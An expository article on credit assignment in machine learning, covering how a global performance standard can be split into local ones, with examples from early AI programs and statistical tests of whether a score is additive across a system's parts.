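# Factoring a learning system and its performance standard into nearly independent parts

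## One score for a system of many parts

In machine learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out how far each part of a system, or each decision it made, is responsible for an overall result. The problem arises because a learning system usually has many parts but only one measure of success, such as games won or patients correctly diagnosed. Improving the system requires changing particular parts, and the single measure does not identify which ones. One solution is factoring, which means splitting the system or the measure into parts that someone can judge or change separately. It works better the less the parts affect one another.

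In 1981 Thomas Dietterich and Bruce Buchanan of Stanford University published *The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems*, a study of how existing programs dealt with credit assignment. The study did not settle when a factoring is proper or how to find one. Researchers are still working on the wider problem of credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey limited to the training of large language models, covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026.

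### The components of a learning system

Dietterich and Buchanan took their vocabulary from an encyclopedia article, *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), which Buchanan had written with Tom Mitchell, Reid Smith and C. Richard Johnson. The article defines a learning system as anything that uses information from one interaction with its environment to do better in later ones. This definition covers adaptive controllers, pattern classifiers and symbolic programs, which separate research communities had until then described in different terms.

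This model divides the work among four components. The performance element does the task by producing an output for each new stimulus. The instance selector picks the training examples. The critic compares the output with a standard of performance, and the learning element turns the critic's findings into specific changes to the rules or numbers that the performance element uses. The components communicate through a shared database called the blackboard. A "world model" holds the system's fixed assumptions, including the definition of the task and the critic's standard.

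These are functions, and a real program may mix them or leave one to a person. For example, the technical-report edition of *Models of Learning Systems* (Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues, 1979) describes a version of Arthur Samuel's checkers program that learned from expert play. Its performance element ranked the plausible moves in a position by a weighted sum of board features. Its instance selector read positions from a list, each paired with an expert's recommended move. The critic checked where the program had ranked the expert's move and always advised that this move should rank above all the others. The learning element then adjusted the weights. A second learning system treated all of this as its performance element and replaced board features that were not helping with others from a predefined list.

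A critic always evaluates, or judges how good the behaviour was. It may also localise an error by finding the parts responsible, and it may recommend a repair. The critic in Donald Waterman's poker program, for example, supplied the bet that the program should have made. Localising an error involves credit assignment. Evaluation needs only a global performance standard, a measure for the behaviour of the whole system, whereas localisation needs local performance standards, each a measure of what one part or decision should have done.

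Samuel's book-move program had an easy learning task because the expert supplied a standard for every move. Another version learned by playing whole games against an opponent, and opponents do not label moves as excellent or poor. A program that learns this way must infer from the results which of its moves were good.

### A lost game of chess

In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the difficulty of dividing credit for a result among the decisions that led to it. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game, but the game ends in a single win, loss or draw.

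Suppose a chess program loses a game in forty moves, having given away a knight for nothing at move 23 and played soundly otherwise. Under the global standard, the only feedback is the loss. If the learning element then weakens the tendency behind every move, it makes one adjustment in the right direction and thirty-nine in the wrong one. Sound moves should turn up in wins more often than in losses, so the wrong adjustments should average out over many games, but this may take far more games than anyone can play.

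Allen Newell, whom Minsky quoted with approval, doubted that the result alone held enough information for a program to learn at all in the time available. A result with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, while picking out one faulty decision among a million takes about 20 bits. The program therefore needs at least thirteen games to find the fault, even if every game is as informative as possible, which games against real opponents won't be.

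Minsky also asked whether one could simply give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works in machines whose connections are independent enough of one another, but that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

### Why smaller units are harder

Credit assignment turns a global standard into local ones, and these can be more or less detailed. In the chess case, the critic might trace the loss to move 23, where the knight should have retreated. It might then conclude that the evaluation function, the formula the program uses to score positions, should have put the retreat above the attack, and that the weight on attacking chances is too high. Identifying the move takes knowledge of chess, but identifying the weight takes knowledge of how the program chose the move. For that the critic needs a trace, a record of the internal decisions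 that led to the output. The 1978 model keeps such decisions on the blackboard, and *Models of Learning Systems* warns that detailed criticism depends on having them.

If the unit to be learned is the entire program, there is no credit to divide among parts. One can play two complete programs against each other a few hundred times and keep the winner, because the global standard already measures the whole program. As the unit gets smaller, more units contribute to the same score, and the effect of each one is harder to detect.

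How much the other parts obscure one part's effect on the score depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a system has *n* parts, each of which works on half of all runs, independently of the rest, and the score counts the parts that worked. We can measure one part's effect by comparing the average score on runs where it worked with the average on runs where it failed. The true difference is 1. The other *n* − 1 parts add noise with a variance of (*n* − 1)/4, so it takes about 4(*n* − 1) runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error. That is 36 runs for ten parts and roughly 4,000 for a thousand. These numbers are tolerable because the score is an additive standard, a sum of terms that each depend on only one part.

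Suppose each part works half the time, independently of the others, and the system succeeds only when every part works. With ten parts, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 runs. With 64 parts, it succeeds about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ runs, and a failure carries almost no information about any particular part.

Even in the milder case, the dilution is a practical problem. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer describe teams of learning agents in which every agent receives the whole team's score as its reward. Each agent has trouble telling the effect of its own actions from the effects of everyone else's, and the difficulty grows with the size of the team.

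Computer programs are close to the all-or-nothing case, and Minsky used a system built by R. M. Friedberg to show what can go wrong when credit goes to parts that are too small. The system tried to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated a program, ran it, and reinforced individual instructions in their fixed locations according to whether the program succeeded. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took on the order of a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Modified versions were only a little worse than chance. Minsky blamed the way the system assigned credit. He argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, and that an instruction has little merit apart from its group. Credit assignment was not the only problem, since changing one instruction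 at a time also meant searching in steps that were too small. Still, Friedberg's project had its real success when it broke the problem into parts and solved them in sequence, without using reinforcement.

### Three ways to reach a local standard

Dietterich and Buchanan found that critics had localised credit and blame in three ways: by asking an outside source, by factoring the global standard, and by experimenting on the performance element.

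Asking an outside source is the simplest method where a source exists. Examples include Samuel's expert moves and TEIRESIAS, a program for improving the rules of the medical adviser MYCIN, in which a person criticised the results, found the rules at fault and suggested the changes. The method takes experts' time and leaves the hard part of the problem to a person. Meeting an expert's local standard also does not always help meet the global one. A beginner who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice meets the local standard but will probably lose the game if they cannot follow it up.

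Factoring the global standard means dividing the overall measure into pieces that correspond to parts of the system. In Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for predicting the mass spectra of molecules, the critic could judge each rule by the predictions that rule had generated, so no expert had to divide the blame among the rules. The method works only if the pieces of the measure match the parts of the system, and someone has to supply that match.

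A critic can experiment by changing one part, keeping the others as they are, running the system again and comparing the scores. This requires no expert or ready-made split of the standard, but the system must be able to run repeatedly under the same conditions. Strictly, the result holds only for the state the other parts were in during the experiment. To apply it to other states, the critic still has to assume that the system factors into nearly independent parts, meaning parts whose interactions are small enough to ignore. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of changing one part depends on the state of another.

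Dietterich and Buchanan left to future research the questions of under what conditions a global standard can properly be factored and how to discover the factoring. These questions matter partly because, in the 1978 model, the performance standard belongs to the world model, which a learning system cannot alter for itself. If the designer has split the standard in the wrong place, the critic will keep assigning credit wrongly however much experience the system gathers. The correction has to come from outside the system, either from the designer or from a higher layer like the one that chose Samuel's board features.

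### Splitting the standard and splitting the system

Factoring a standard and factoring a system are different operations, and either can be possible without the other.

Suppose two programs run on separate machines with no link between them. Each picks Monday or Tuesday for a meeting, and the pair scores 1 if the days agree and 0 if they do not. The system splits perfectly, since one can rewrite either program without changing the other. But the standard does not split, because the value of each program's answer depends on the other's. If the other program picks Monday, switching from Monday to Tuesday lowers the score by one point; if the other picks Tuesday, the same switch raises it by one. The effect of the switch therefore differs by two points between the two cases, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

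In the opposite case, the standard separates cleanly into parts but the system does not. An example is a diagnostic program that earns one point for each of ten illnesses it correctly judges present or absent. This standard is additive over the ten diagnoses, and a critic can immediately tell which ones were wrong. But if all ten depend on one shared table of symptom weights, raising the weight of fever to correct the malaria diagnosis may make the influenza diagnosis wrong.

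To improve parts one at a time, a designer needs a score that separates into terms that each depend on one part, when written as a function of what the designer can change. Neatly separated components or scoring criteria are weak evidence that the score does this.

### Credit among parts and credit among moments

The lost chess game raises two questions: which of the forty moves was the mistake, and which part of the program, such as the evaluation function or the search, produced it? Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, call the first question temporal credit assignment and the second structural credit assignment. According to the teaching page *Reinforcement Learning*, a single reward for a whole sequence of actions answers neither question.

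Researchers use the term "credit assignment" differently. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as associating actions with their long-term consequences, which covers only temporal credit. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* covers both temporal and structural credit, and assigns structural credit to the "component structures, or internal decisions" that may have produced an action. For Agogino and Tumer, the parts are whole agents, like the players in a team of soccer robots. Solving one problem need not solve the other. If an expert supplies the move for every checkers position, there is no temporal problem left, but the learning element must still decide which weights to adjust.

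The two are still closely related, and Agogino and Tumer show how to turn one into the other. For example, a traveller might move from square to square on a grid and collect rewards. Each square can have its own small learner, which chooses one of four directions before the journey starts, and the traveller follows these choices. The sum of the rewards is then the score of the team of learners, and the sequential decisions have become separate parts of one system. The difficulty is that a learner on a square the traveller never reaches has no effect on the score, and whether the traveller reaches it depends on the learners along the way. Decisions in a sequence therefore tend to interact.

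Answering the question of 1981 takes several steps, in order. Someone must first propose a split to test, usually by matching pieces of the standard to parts of the system. The next steps are to check whether the score separates along the proposed lines, run controlled experiments on single parts, and determine how large an error the remaining interactions can cause, especially where parts influence one another over time. A split can pass these checks and still mislead, so one must also confirm that the whole system improves when its parts improve by their local standards. It then makes sense to let a program learn a factoring from data, because the checks can distinguish a good factoring from a bad one. The same steps apply to language models and agents. For some systems no factoring will pass the tests, and their designers need another approach.

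## Matching pieces of the standard to parts of the system

A designer can propose a factoring by hand in four steps:

1. List the parts that the learning element can change, such as rules, plan steps or single decisions.
2. Look for structure inside the global standard. The result may consist of many separate observations, or the goal may combine several conditions.
3. Use the trace to link each piece of the standard to the parts that produced it.
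4. Write down the links between parts that the split ignores.

The last step, listing what a critic ignores, is easy to skip because the critic works the same way without the list. But without it, nobody knows which links to test. Three programs that Dietterich and Buchanan examined illustrate the steps. Meta-DENDRAL's split came from the form of its data, HACKER's from the way it wrote plans, and the poker player's from a written theory of the game.

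### Meta-DENDRAL and the lines of a spectrum

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. The resulting spectrum is a row of lines, in which each line's position gives the mass of a fragment and its height shows how common that fragment was. To predict a spectrum, a chemist needs rules about which bonds in a molecule will break. Buchanan, Smith and colleagues (1976), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference*, reported how Meta-DENDRAL formed such rules automatically.

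The parts to improve are the rules. Each rule predicts a cleavage, or broken bond, in a particular kind of chemical setting. The global standard is how well the simulated spectrum of a known molecule agrees with the measured one. This standard can be split into pieces because a spectrum is a set of lines, which the critic can check separately.

The trace came from a component called INTSUM. According to Dietterich and Buchanan, it annotated each simulated line with the one to three cleavages that produced it. The critic could then work back from a wrong line to a cleavage, and then to the rule that predicted that cleavage.

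The butanone molecule, for example, consists of a CO group with a CH₃ group on one side and a C₂H₅ group on the other. Their masses are 28, 15 and 29, for a total of 72. Suppose a "methyl rule" predicts a break beside the CH₃ group and an "ethyl rule" predicts a break beside the C₂H₅ group. If we count only the fragments that keep the CO group, the methyl rule alone gives a line at 57, the ethyl rule alone gives one at 43, and the two together give one at 28. If the measured spectrum has no line at 43, the critic can trace the error to the ethyl rule.

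If only the line at 28 is missing, the annotation lists both rules but doesn't show how to divide the blame between them. Each rule has a correct line of its own, so both rules are probably right, and the mistake is to assume that both breaks happen in the same molecule. Blaming both rules in full would weaken two good rules, and halving the blame would only weaken them more slowly. It is better to judge each rule on the lines it produced alone and to treat the shared lines as evidence about the combination. This works only if each rule has enough lines of its own.

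The annotations have other limits. A C₂H₄ fragment also has a mass of 28, to the nearest whole number, so a measured line can match a prediction even though a different fragment produced it. A measured line that matches no simulated line has no annotation, so it shows that something is missing from the rules but not where.

The instrument divided the standard into lines, and people supplied the chemical model that connected lines to cleavages. The learning process discovered neither the division nor the model. The split ignores the effect of one cleavage on another in the same molecule.

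### HACKER and the order of goals

HACKER, which Gerald Sussman built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote short programs for stacking toy blocks in a simulated world. A hand in this world could lift one block at a time, and only if nothing was on top of it. In *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, Sussman (1973) presented HACKER as a problem solver that improves with practice. It kept a library of procedures for different types of problem and wrote a new procedure when none of the stored ones applied.

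Here the parts are the steps of a plan, and the global standard is the final arrangement of the blocks. Dietterich and Buchanan describe a critic that compares the effect of each simulated step with the effect the planner expected. The expected effect serves as a local standard, which takes no extra work to obtain because the planner wrote each step to achieve a particular effect.

Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973) explains how HACKER kept track of these purposes. Comments in the code recorded the purpose of each step, such as clearing the top of block A so that the hand could lift A. Once a step had achieved its goal, HACKER marked the result as protected until the larger goal was complete. If a later step was about to undo a protected result, the run stopped with an error that identified the result at risk.

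To achieve two goals together, HACKER wrote code that achieved them one after the other, in the order given. This relies on the linearity assumption, that a planner can plan for each goal independently and then join the plans end to end.

Suppose blocks A, B and C all stand on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER's code first puts A on B, which has exactly the expected effect. It then needs to lift B, so it must take A off again, and this triggers the protection error. The failure appears only while the program is working on B, but the fault is in the order of the goals rather than in either step.

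Sussman's debugging method finds this fault by tracing the nested procedure calls upwards from the error. The hand cannot lift B until B is clear, and every way of clearing B takes A off it, so there is no other way to achieve the second goal. The method can resolve the conflict only where the code combines the two goals, which it does by swapping their order. Sussman had not yet coded this debugging knowledge when he wrote the *Progress Report*, so his account of it describes a design.

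A trace can also show that a successful repair is in the wrong place. If the goal is to put both A and B on top of C, HACKER by default puts A in the middle of C, which leaves no room for B. It can fix this by pushing A aside before placing B. The final arrangement is then correct, but the same repair would cause trouble if another block were already standing on A. HACKER therefore checks for any block it moved twice with no other manipulation in between, because it should have put that block in the right place the first time. It uses the history of moves to find the step that first placed A, and changes that step to put A near the edge.

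These repairs change one procedure and leave the linearity assumption alone. In the tower example, the swap goes into the procedure for three-block towers. The general coding rule for joint goals doesn't change, so HACKER will draft its next joint plan under the same assumption. This fits Sussman's view that programmers rarely start from nothing and usually patch a program that is almost right. An assumption that often holds is a good source of such programs. Keeping the assumption also avoids a large search, since ten joint goals have 3,628,800 possible orders and HACKER starts with just one. The drawback is that HACKER responds to conflicts only by adding patches, however many conflicts occur.

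Some conflicts cannot be fixed by changing the order of the goals. In the Sussman anomaly, C starts on top of A, B is beside them on the table, and the goal is the same tower. If the program gets A onto B first, it must later take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, as the patched procedure does, A ends up under both of the other blocks. The plan in Cardiff University's *Blocks World* interleaves the two goals. It moves C to the table to free A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

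From this starting position, getting A onto B takes two moves on its own, and getting B onto C takes one. The interleaved plan achieves both goals in three moves. Finishing one goal before starting the other, and then restoring whatever was undone, takes five moves in one order and seven in the other. The minimum move counts for the two goals therefore add up even though a planner cannot work on the goals separately, so a designer who looked only at those counts would wrongly conclude that the linearity assumption was safe.

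Later planners dropped the assumption. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985) describes TWEAK, a planner that starts with an empty plan and adds steps and restrictions on their order as they become necessary. The paper proves that TWEAK is correct and complete, meaning that its plans work and that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

### A separate verdict on each poker bet

A round of poker may contain several bets but ends in a single gain or loss. In *Machine Learning of Heuristics*, Donald Waterman (1968) wanted a program to learn draw poker through ordinary play, without a teacher, so he needed another source of judgements on individual bets. He used logical deduction, and gave the program the rules of poker, axioms about the game, and general statements about how to maximise a score.

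Each time the program bets after the exchange of cards, it saves a description of the situation. If the round ends with a call, the opponent's hand becomes visible. The program then goes through its bets one at a time and tries to prove which action would have maximised its score.

In one of Waterman's worked examples, the program has the weaker hand, but the opponent's hand is also bad. The program works backwards from the goal of maximising its score. It can't prove that its hand would win a comparison, but it would win the pot if the opponent dropped out. Under one axiom, the opponent will probably drop out if the opponent's hand is bad, the program bluffs, and there was no earlier high bet in the round. Another axiom counts a high bet on the weaker hand as a bluff. The program concludes that it should have bet high.

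Earlier bets influence later ones, and Waterman represented this influence with predicates, statements that the program sets to true or false for each situation. They include whether the opponent's last bet was high, whether the pot is large, and whether there was an earlier high bet. The critic can judge a bet from these predicates without replaying the round, but only if they capture everything relevant about the earlier betting. If two betting histories give every predicate the same value, the critic must treat them as equivalent, even if an expert player would respond to them differently.

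The proofs handle a bet's effects on later play more crudely. In the bluffing example, the opponent will only probably drop under the axiom, but the proof treats the drop, which would end the round, as certain. If the program instead bet low, the opponent raised and the program then made another decision, the critic judges that later decision too, even though it would never have happened if the program had followed the critic's advice.

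The axioms often allow more than one action. In the first training round that Waterman printed, the program held three sixes and made two bets. Both a low bet and a high bet were acceptable each time, and the program chose the low bet as the lesson. Waterman's method breaks such ties at random.

Once the program knows what the bet should have been, it still has to find the rule at fault. Waterman stored the rules in an ordered list, and the first rule that fits the situation decides the bet. A bad bet can therefore be traced to a single rule, but that may not be the rule to change. The rule that fired may be too broad, a better rule higher up may be too narrow, or the right rule may not exist. Waterman's program tries repairs in a fixed order. It first tries to widen a suitable rule above the one that fired. If that fails, it looks for a suitable rule below and narrows any rules that block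 it. If that also fails, it inserts a new rule immediately above the one that fired. This order is a convention for choosing a repair and doesn't prove which rule was wrong.

The critic also has access to the opponent's cards, which the learning program does not. Two situations that look identical during play may call for different bets depending on those cards, so the program can receive what appears to be inconsistent advice. After 57 training trials, the program's bets agreed with the axioms in 82% of 50 test situations, 58 percentage points more than before training. In another experiment, the teacher was a program with a complete set of betting rules, and agreement came close to 100% after 29 trials. Waterman thought the hidden cards probably explained the difference.

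The program learns nothing from a round that ends with a drop, because the opponent's cards stay hidden. During training, it therefore calls whenever its rules recommend dropping, so that it can see the cards and work out whether dropping would have been right. This gives the critic its evidence, but the program has to play differently in training from how it will play later.

Waterman supplied the axioms and predicates by hand, along with a table of reasons why each variable might matter to each bet. For example, the table links a low bet to a small pot. He proposed learning this table from experience as future work.

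### What a split by hand requires

A split needs structure in the standard, but that structure does not have to come from the score. A poker score is as uninformative as a chess result, and Waterman found the structure in a theory of the game, whose axioms had to determine after the fact what a good bet was. A similar theory for chess would have to show why a quiet move at move 12 mattered at move 40. If a designer could write that theory down, the program would have much less to learn.

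The pieces of the standard must also correspond to the parts that can change. In the solution to the Sussman anomaly, the goal has two conditions but the plan has three moves. Moving C to the table satisfies neither condition, so a critic that checked only the conditions would have no basis for crediting that move. HACKER's purpose comments provide one by linking a preparatory move to the step it makes possible. When the system is divided more finely than the standard, the designer needs an intermediate purpose of this kind for each part.

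A trace has to be selective as well as complete. Waterman's ordered list is useful because one rule decides each bet. In Samuel's checkers program, all the weights together ranked the moves, so a full record of a bad choice would include every weight. That record is enough to calculate how much each feature added to the move's score, but not to identify a single faulty weight. The trace must also record what actually produced the output, which also matters when people grade a language model's reasoning step by step.

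Finally, the designer should state which connections the split represents and which it ignores. Waterman's predicates represent the effect of earlier bets on the present one. HACKER assumes that its goals are independent, and its protection marks raise an error when one goal is about to undo another. Meta-DENDRAL's annotations show which lines involve more than one cleavage, and therefore where the assumption of independent rules needs checking. In each case the designer can name pairs of parts that may interact and vary them together to measure how much the score departs from a simple sum.

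## Testing whether the standard separates

For parts in states x₁ to xₙ, an additive standard has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where c is a constant and each g, which depends on one part only, can serve as a local standard. A designer who has listed the links that a split ignores can test them one pair at a time, and each test takes four scores.

### The interaction between two parts

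Suppose each of two parts has an old version, 0, and a new version, 1. Let f(1,0) be the average score with the new first part and the old second part, and so on. The interaction between the parts is

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

This is the effect of upgrading the first part when the second is new, f(1,1) − f(0,1), minus the effect of the same upgrade when the second is old, f(1,0) − f(0,0). Swapping the roles of the two parts gives the same number.

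If f(0,0) = 10, f(1,0) = 14 and f(0,1) = 13, the first upgrade alone adds 4 points and the second alone adds 3. If the two together score 17, then I = 0 and the gains add up. If they score 20, then I = 3. The first upgrade then adds 4 points with the old second part and 7 with the new one, so no single number describes its contribution.

Real scores are usually noisy. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 5 and the designer makes 100 runs in each of the four cases. Each average then has a standard error of 5/√100 = 0.5. Since I combines four independent averages, its variance is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and its standard error is also 1. An estimate of 3 would be hard to attribute to chance, but an estimate of 0 would still be compatible with interactions from about −2 to 2. Halving that range would take 400 runs per case. The original 400 runs, 100 per case, give the average effect of one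 upgrade with a standard error of only 0.5, so an experiment can be large enough to show what each part does but too small to show whether the parts interact.

It helps to decide beforehand how large an interaction must be to matter, and to accept the split only if all plausible values of the interaction are smaller than that. Looking for "significant" interactions is a poor substitute, because ten parts form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about two of them will look significant even if nothing interacts.

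With more than two parts, the interaction between a pair may depend on the settings of the others. If every pair has zero interaction in every setting of the remaining parts, the standard is additive, because each upgrade has the same effect whichever upgrades came before it, and the total gain is the sum of the gains from single upgrades. Zero interaction in just one setting doesn't prove additivity. In a system that succeeds only when all ten parts work, any two parts have zero interaction as long as one of the other eight is broken. If each of the ten parts has two versions, there are 45 pairs and 256 settings of the other eight parts for each pair. That makes 11,520 combinations, so a practical test can only sample them.

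### Shares of the variance

Functional analysis of variance replaces this long list of interactions with a few averages. The score becomes the sum of an overall mean, a main effect for each part, an interaction effect for each pair, and further effects for larger groups. Every effect averages to zero over each part it involves. If the states of the parts vary independently, the variances of these effects add to the variance of the score.

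In the example with a final score of 20, suppose the four cases are equally likely. The mean is 14.25 and the variance is 13.1875. Upgrading the first part raises the score by 5.5 on average, so its main effect is 2.75 above or below the mean and contributes 7.5625 to the variance. The second part's main effect contributes 5.0625. The interaction effect is I/4 = 0.75 in either direction and contributes 0.5625. The interaction therefore accounts for about 4.3% of the variance, and the two main effects for 57.3% and 38.4%.

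These shares are called Sobol indices. A part's first-order index covers only its main effect, while its total index also includes every interaction that involves it. For the first part, the two indices are 57.3% and 61.6%. If the first-order indices of all the parts sum to 100%, the score is additive over the ranges in which the parts vary. A common sampling scheme estimates both indices for all *n* parts with N(n + 2) runs, where N is the size of the basic sample. Ten parts and a sample of 1,000 require 12,000 runs, and the designer doesn't have to guess beforehand which pairs interact.

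The shares depend on how often each version occurs. If each part is new in 90% of cases instead of half, the interaction's share falls from 4.3% to about 1%, although I is still 3. Sobol indices therefore measure a system under a particular pattern of use, which also changes when a designer changes the parts.

### What a good approximation guarantees

Few real scores are exactly additive, so it is useful to know how much a designer can lose by pretending that one is. Suppose an additive score g is within *e* points of the true score f for every possible combination of parts. The designer chooses each part to maximise its own term in g, and the resulting combination is *a*. Let *b* be the combination that is truly best. Then

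f(a) ≥ g(a) − e ≥ g(b) − e ≥ f(b) − 2e.

The first and last steps hold because g is never off by more than *e*. The middle step holds because maximising each term of a sum maximises the sum, so *a* maximises g. Choosing the parts separately therefore loses at most 2*e* points.

For two parts with two versions each, the smallest possible *e* is |I|/4, where I is the interaction. An additive score has no interaction, so its four errors must together account for all of I. When I = 3, an additive score can come within 0.75 points of the actual score for every combination, and choosing each part separately loses at most 1.5 points. Here it loses nothing, because each upgrade looks good on its own and using both gives the best score.

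The bound is weakest for the two programs that had to agree on a meeting day. With scores of 1 and 0, their interaction has a size of 2. The best additive approximation is ½ for every combination, so it is always off by ½, and the bound allows a loss of one point, the entire range of the score. The programs can actually lose that point, because the approximation rates both days equally and gives neither program a reason to pick the same day as the other.

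If one version of a part beats another by more than 2*e* in its own term, it is also better under the full standard, whatever the other parts are doing. The designer can settle these cases separately and test parts jointly only when the versions are closer.

The guarantee has two conditions. The bound *e* must include errors in estimating the terms as well as the interactions they leave out, and the designer must be free to combine any version of one part with any version of another. A shared budget breaks the second condition, and so does a score that is undefined for some combinations. *A Benchmark of 25 Nonlinear Functions with Domain-Induced Discontinuity-Like for Global Optimization* (2026) deals with functions that are undefined at some points. When such a function is separable, one can often check each variable separately for forbidden values, but otherwise whether a point is allowed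 depends on the variables jointly.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The guarantee requires a bound that holds for every combination. Bounding the average is not enough, because choosing the best-looking version of each part selects one particular combination, and a bound on the average may not hold for it.

Suppose a system has ten parts and scores one point for each part that is a new version. New versions use more memory, and when all ten parts are new, the system runs out of memory and scores 0. Counting the new parts predicts the score correctly in 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, with an average error of about 0.01 points. If all combinations are equally likely, all interactions together account for about 3.9% of the variance in the score, slightly less than in the earlier example with two parts.

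Every term in the additive score favours the new version, so choosing each part separately produces the one combination that fails. It scores 0, whereas a combination with nine new parts would have scored 9. Ignoring a 3.9% share therefore loses the entire score here, although ignoring a 4.3% share in the two-part example did not lower the score.

Testing the upgrades in pairs on the old system also finds nothing wrong, because the crash needs all ten. Testing a hundred combinations drawn at random would miss it about nine times in ten. Running the selected combination before adopting it would reveal this failure in a single test, but would not show which other combination is best.

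Signed averages are even worse, because if two parts help each other in half the settings and hinder each other equally in the rest, their average interaction is zero. Squaring the interactions before averaging, as the variance shares do, prevents this cancellation, but the average can still hide a rare exception.

### Changing the scale

Whether two parts interact also depends on the units of the score. Suppose the four scores are 2, 4, 6 and 12, in the order f(0,0), f(1,0), f(0,1), f(1,1). Then I = 12 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 4. But the first upgrade always doubles the score and the second always triples it, so the logarithms add exactly:

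log 12 − log 4 − log 6 + log 2 = 0.

When outcomes are certain, taking logarithms of the scores doesn't change which combination is best, because a higher score always has a higher logarithm. The guarantee then limits the proportion of the score that can be lost, rather than the number of points. If an additive approximation is within *d* of the score's natural logarithm everywhere, choosing each part separately keeps at least a fraction exp(−2*d*) of the best possible score, which is about 90% when *d* is 0.05.

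If scores vary from run to run and the goal is a high average, averaging the logarithms of the scores instead can change which version is chosen. A version that scores 2 or 12 with equal probability averages 7, so it is better than one that always scores 6. But its average logarithm corresponds to a score of √24, or about 4.9, so a critic that averages logarithms would choose the version that always scores 6.

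The solution, where possible, is to average the scores before taking the logarithm. If each part multiplies the score by an independent random factor, the expected score is the product of the expected factors, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per part. This also works for systems that either succeed or fail. A single failed run scores 0, which has no logarithm, but if all the parts must work and they fail independently, the logarithm of the probability of success is also a sum with one term per part.

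Some interactions remain under every change of scale. In the meeting example, the better choice for one program depends on what the other chooses, so any transformation that keeps a match above a mismatch still leaves an interaction.

### Independence tests from utility theory

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists and decision analysts studied the similar question of when a sum of terms can represent a person's preferences among complicated options. Their tests are useful where the global standard is somebody's judgement and no program can compute it.

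In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions for an additive form that use only the order in which a person ranks options. Suppose a buyer ranks laptops that have the same price but different weights and battery lives. If the ranking stays the same whatever that price is, weight and battery life together are preferentially independent of price. Debreu showed that if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, at least three attributes matter, and the attributes vary continuously, then some increasing transformation of the person's score is additive. It is enough to check that every pair of attributes is independent of the rest. With only two attributes, the ranking must meet a further condition.

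This test ignores the original scale, so it works on scores like 2, 4, 6 and 12. It can show that a suitable scale exists, but not that anyone wants to maximise the average on that scale.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied conditions that do fix the scale. In the two-part case, a person compares two lotteries. The first gives either both new versions or both old versions, with equal probability. The second gives a new version of only the first part or only the second, with equal probability. Each new version appears half the time in both lotteries, so the lotteries differ only in how they pair the versions. The person's utility is additive if they are indifferent between such lotteries whichever versions are compared.

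With scores of 2, 4, 6 and 12, the first lottery averages 7 and the second 5. The gap is I/2, so Fishburn's condition is another form of the four-score test. One can test it by asking an expert about preferences, without asking for any numbers.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, used a weaker condition called utility independence. It holds for a part if the person's preferences among lotteries over that part's versions stay the same whatever the fixed state of the others. For two parts that are utility independent of each other, the utility has the form

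u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ each depend on one part. The last term is an interaction, so the standard is not additive unless k₃ is zero. Still, the designer can choose each part separately, because the best version of one part does not depend on the other. Separate choice thus requires less than additivity does. What the designer cannot do is give each part a fixed number of points of credit.

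### Differential grouping

A designer who cannot name the likely interactions has to search for them. Numerical optimisation has methods for this, in which the parts are the variables of a function whose value the program can compute without having its formula.

Omidvar, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Co-Evolution With Differential Grouping for Large Scale Optimization*, applied the four-score test to functions of 1,000 variables. Their method, differential grouping, works as follows:

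1. Set every variable to its lowest value. Move one variable to its highest value and record the change in the score.
2. Move a second variable to the middle of its range, make the same change to the first variable, and record the new change in the score.
3. If the two changes differ by more than a small threshold, place the two variables in one group.
4. Compare the first variable with all the others in this way, remove its group from the list, and start again with the next variable.

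The method puts all variables with no detected interactions into one group of separable variables. The number of evaluations it needs depends on the groups it finds. For 20 groups of 50 variables it needs 21,000, because each pass removes 50 variables from the list. For 1,000 fully separable variables it needs 1,001,000, because each pass removes only one. The experiments allowed three million evaluations in total, so about a third were used to confirm that none of the variables interacted.

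Omidvar and colleagues tested the method on 20 benchmark functions and grouped the interacting variables perfectly on 13 of them. The choice of threshold mattered a great deal on some of the others. With a threshold of 0.001, the method correctly grouped the variables of one function that had 500 separable variables. With a threshold of 0.000001, it treated all but 26 of these 500 as interacting, and its accuracy on the variables that did interact fell from 100% to 25.6%. When the scores are large, rounding errors can exceed a small threshold. A large threshold misses weak interactions, and raising it to 0.1 reduced the accuracy on another function from 99.2% to 58.2%.

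The method also breaks up chains. Consider the function

f = x₁² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)².

Here x₂ interacts with x₃, and x₃ with x₄, but x₂ and x₄ don't interact directly. Starting from x₂, differential grouping finds x₃ and removes both from the list. When it reaches x₄, no variable that interacts with x₄ is left, so it classifies x₄ as separable. The Rosenbrock function, a common test problem, is a long chain of this kind. On three of the four benchmarks based on it, differential grouping's accuracy was between 8% and 26%.

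A third weakness, which Omidvar and colleagues point out, is that the method can miss an interaction if all four test points lie in a region where the variables are separable. In most of their benchmarks the variables interact everywhere, so success on them is limited evidence about systems whose parts interact only under unusual conditions. For example, the system that runs out of memory when all ten parts are new would pass every pairwise test starting from the old versions.

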